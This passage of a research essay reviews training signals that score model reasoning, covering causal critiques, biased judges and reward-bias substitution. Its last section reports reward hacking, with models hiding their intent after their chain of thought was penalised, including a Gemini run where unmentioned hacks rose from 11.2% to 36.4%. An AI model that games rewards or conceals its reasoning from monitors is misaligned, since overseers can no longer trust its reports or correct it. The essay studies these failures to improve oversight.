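Chang and Geng, who also gave a version of the equal-score argument, propose a training signal for cases where nobody knows the right answer. Their method, Epistemic Regret Minimization, checks a model's written reasoning for common causal mistakes, such as overlooking a confounder (a shared cause that makes two things correlate) or treating a correlation as if it showed what an intervention would do.

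The proposed training objective adds two terms to the usual loss on the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{ep}} + \mu \mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}.$$

The epistemic regret $R_{\text{ep}}$ measures how far the model's predictions about interventions are from the actual results, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$ penalises inconsistencies in the model's causal picture. A model that reaches the right answer from a wrong causal picture has no task loss but still has epistemic regret.

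Their main theorem concerns a hidden common cause. Suppose half of people are in a friendly mood, which makes them speak kindly and usually makes them smile. If 90% of these people smile and 10% of the others do, then 90% of those who smile also speak kindly. A model that predicts kind words from smiles will be rewarded equally often whether smiles cause kind words or moods cause both. But if a director tells randomly chosen people to smile, only half will speak kindly, the same as in the whole population. Chang and Geng prove that a learner can't rule out the false causal link using a reward based only on the two observed variables, but can eventually do so if it records the results of its own interventions.

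The proof requires the learner itself to set the variable, independently of its usual causes. An agent that runs code or changes a database entry can sometimes do this, but a model trained on recorded clips can't.

In a simulation of this situation, a learner that received only outcome rewards became 99% confident in the false link. One that also learned from interventions reduced its confidence to 1% within about 50 episodes. Over 500 episodes, the first learner's total regret was 349.2 and the second's was 8.8. Because only the second learner had access to interventions, the result shows the value of that information more than the value of critique.

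The tests on language models involved no training. Chang and Geng gave models 1,360 questions where the answer suggested by correlation is wrong, then asked each model to reconsider its mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31.4% of its mistakes and GPT-5.2 corrected 24.5% when asked only whether they were sure. With a causal critique, they corrected 90.5% and 77.6%. But this critique drew on the benchmark's own explanations and told the models that they had been wrong.

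Critiques without such help were less effective. When a judge read only the question and the model's reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 55.9% of its mistakes, compared with 34.5% when the critique left out causal vocabulary. This form of critique never led either model to abandon a right answer in about 300 tests. However, the benefit didn't always come from the causal content. In a larger comparison using critiques of equal length, GPT-5.2 corrected 69.9% of its mistakes with causal terms and 74.5% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

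In another experiment, Chang and Geng compared a sound version of their procedure with a deliberately faulty one on 466 questions that GPT-4o had initially got wrong. A judge assessing the reasoning found it correlational in 10.3% of cases under the sound version and 60.3% under the faulty one, but accuracy differed by only about 8 points. A developer who used the judge's score as a reward would be optimising a score only loosely related to accuracy.

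### When the judge shares the shortcut

Each method that scores reasoning depends on a judge, and the judge may favour the cue as well. In case C, the smile route earns 0.9 on average for its answers and the evidence route earns 0.8. Suppose a judge adds a bonus $b$ for reasoning it approves of, and approves of evidence-based reasoning with probability $g$ and smile-based reasoning with probability $h$. The evidence route earns more only if

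$$b\,(g - h) > 0.1.$$

With a bonus of 0.5, the judge must approve evidence-based reasoning at least 20 percentage points more often than reasoning that uses the shortcut. A judge that approves reasoning from smiles nearly as often as reasoning from tone won't meet this condition, and one that approves reasoning from smiles more often will make the shortcut stronger than training on final answers alone would.

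Chen and colleagues argue that an imperfect judge can still work as long as its shortcuts differ from those of the model in training. They suggest using several different judges to make this more likely. This seems reasonable for accidental cues, such as a watermark in one dataset, which a judge trained on other data would not have learned to favour. It is least likely to hold for stereotyped shortcuts, because a judge that learned from similar text will probably have picked up the same associations, and several such judges may all share them.

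Social-R1's content score could also introduce a shortcut. The o3 model saw the correct answer before writing the reference reasoning for each question, then ranked other passages against that reference. If a label counts as correct only because a smile swayed the annotators, o3 may well cite the smile to justify it. The resulting reward model agreed with experts on 87.5% of 200 pairs. That figure doesn't show whether the reward model's errors were random or tended to favour a particular cue, and only errors that consistently favour a cue would teach the model a shortcut.

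Narrower judgments are easier to trust. In the tool-use study, penalizing unnecessary tool calls worked partly because a judge can usually tell whether a mathematics problem needs a web search.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Even an accurate penalty may only replace one bias with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with GRPO against a learned reward model. Such reward models often favour long answers, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for each token. The table compares training without the penalty and with the strongest one they tried.

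| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with open-ended questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have seen the shorter answers but missed the harm. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the base model's level, which rules out the rest of the training as the cause.

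Lamparth and colleagues explain why ordinary checks miss this. To remove a bias from a reward $\tilde R$, a developer can estimate how strongly the reward depends on a feature $\phi_i$ over a fixed set of responses, and subtract that dependence:

$$\tilde R'(x,y) = \tilde R(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

On the same responses, the measured dependence on $\phi_i$ is exactly zero, so the correction appears to have worked. But training then leads the model to write different responses, in which the features may be related differently. The paper proves that no score computed on the fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every response is known. Comparing the outputs of models trained with and without the correction can distinguish them, provided the developer also tracks the other features that the model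 might exploit. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had been reported with all the necessary evidence.

These experiments used learned reward models rather than checks of the final answer, but the same thing could happen in the smile example. Suppose that, in case C, cheerful music agrees with the label on 85% of clips, while the evidence from the words and tone agrees on 80%. If a penalty stops the model from using the smile, the model can earn more reward by switching to the music than by reading the words and tone. The projection method from the video study could have the same problem, since a model could switch from text cues to visual cues.

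### Penalising what the model writes

Using a judge to score the chain of thought can also teach a model to leave things out of it. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model for planning to exploit loopholes did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent.

Google found a similar effect while developing Gemini 4 Argon, whose safety work Dragan and Popa (2026) present in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for reward hacking (earning reward through a loophole) accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less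 frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks grew by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start (11 silent and 89 open) would have become 126 by the end (46 silent and 80 open). On this estimate, open hacks fell by only about a tenth, while hacking vocabulary fell by more than half. Judging progress by the wording would therefore give a badly mistaken picture of the model's behaviour.

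In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This links the change in wording to the penalty, but doesn't show that the penalty also caused the increase in hacking. Google now avoids training against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, according to a passage of the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

Process supervision scores the written reasoning, so it carries some of this risk. The risk is probably smaller in long calculations than on a question like "friendly or unfriendly?", where the answer depends less on the written steps. If a judge penalises reasoning from smiles, the easiest way for the model to avoid the penalty may be to stop mentioning them. A developer can check for this by switching the smile in a set of clips and counting how often the answer changes, before and after training.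 If mentions of smiles become rare but the answers still change as often, training has removed the shortcut only from the text.
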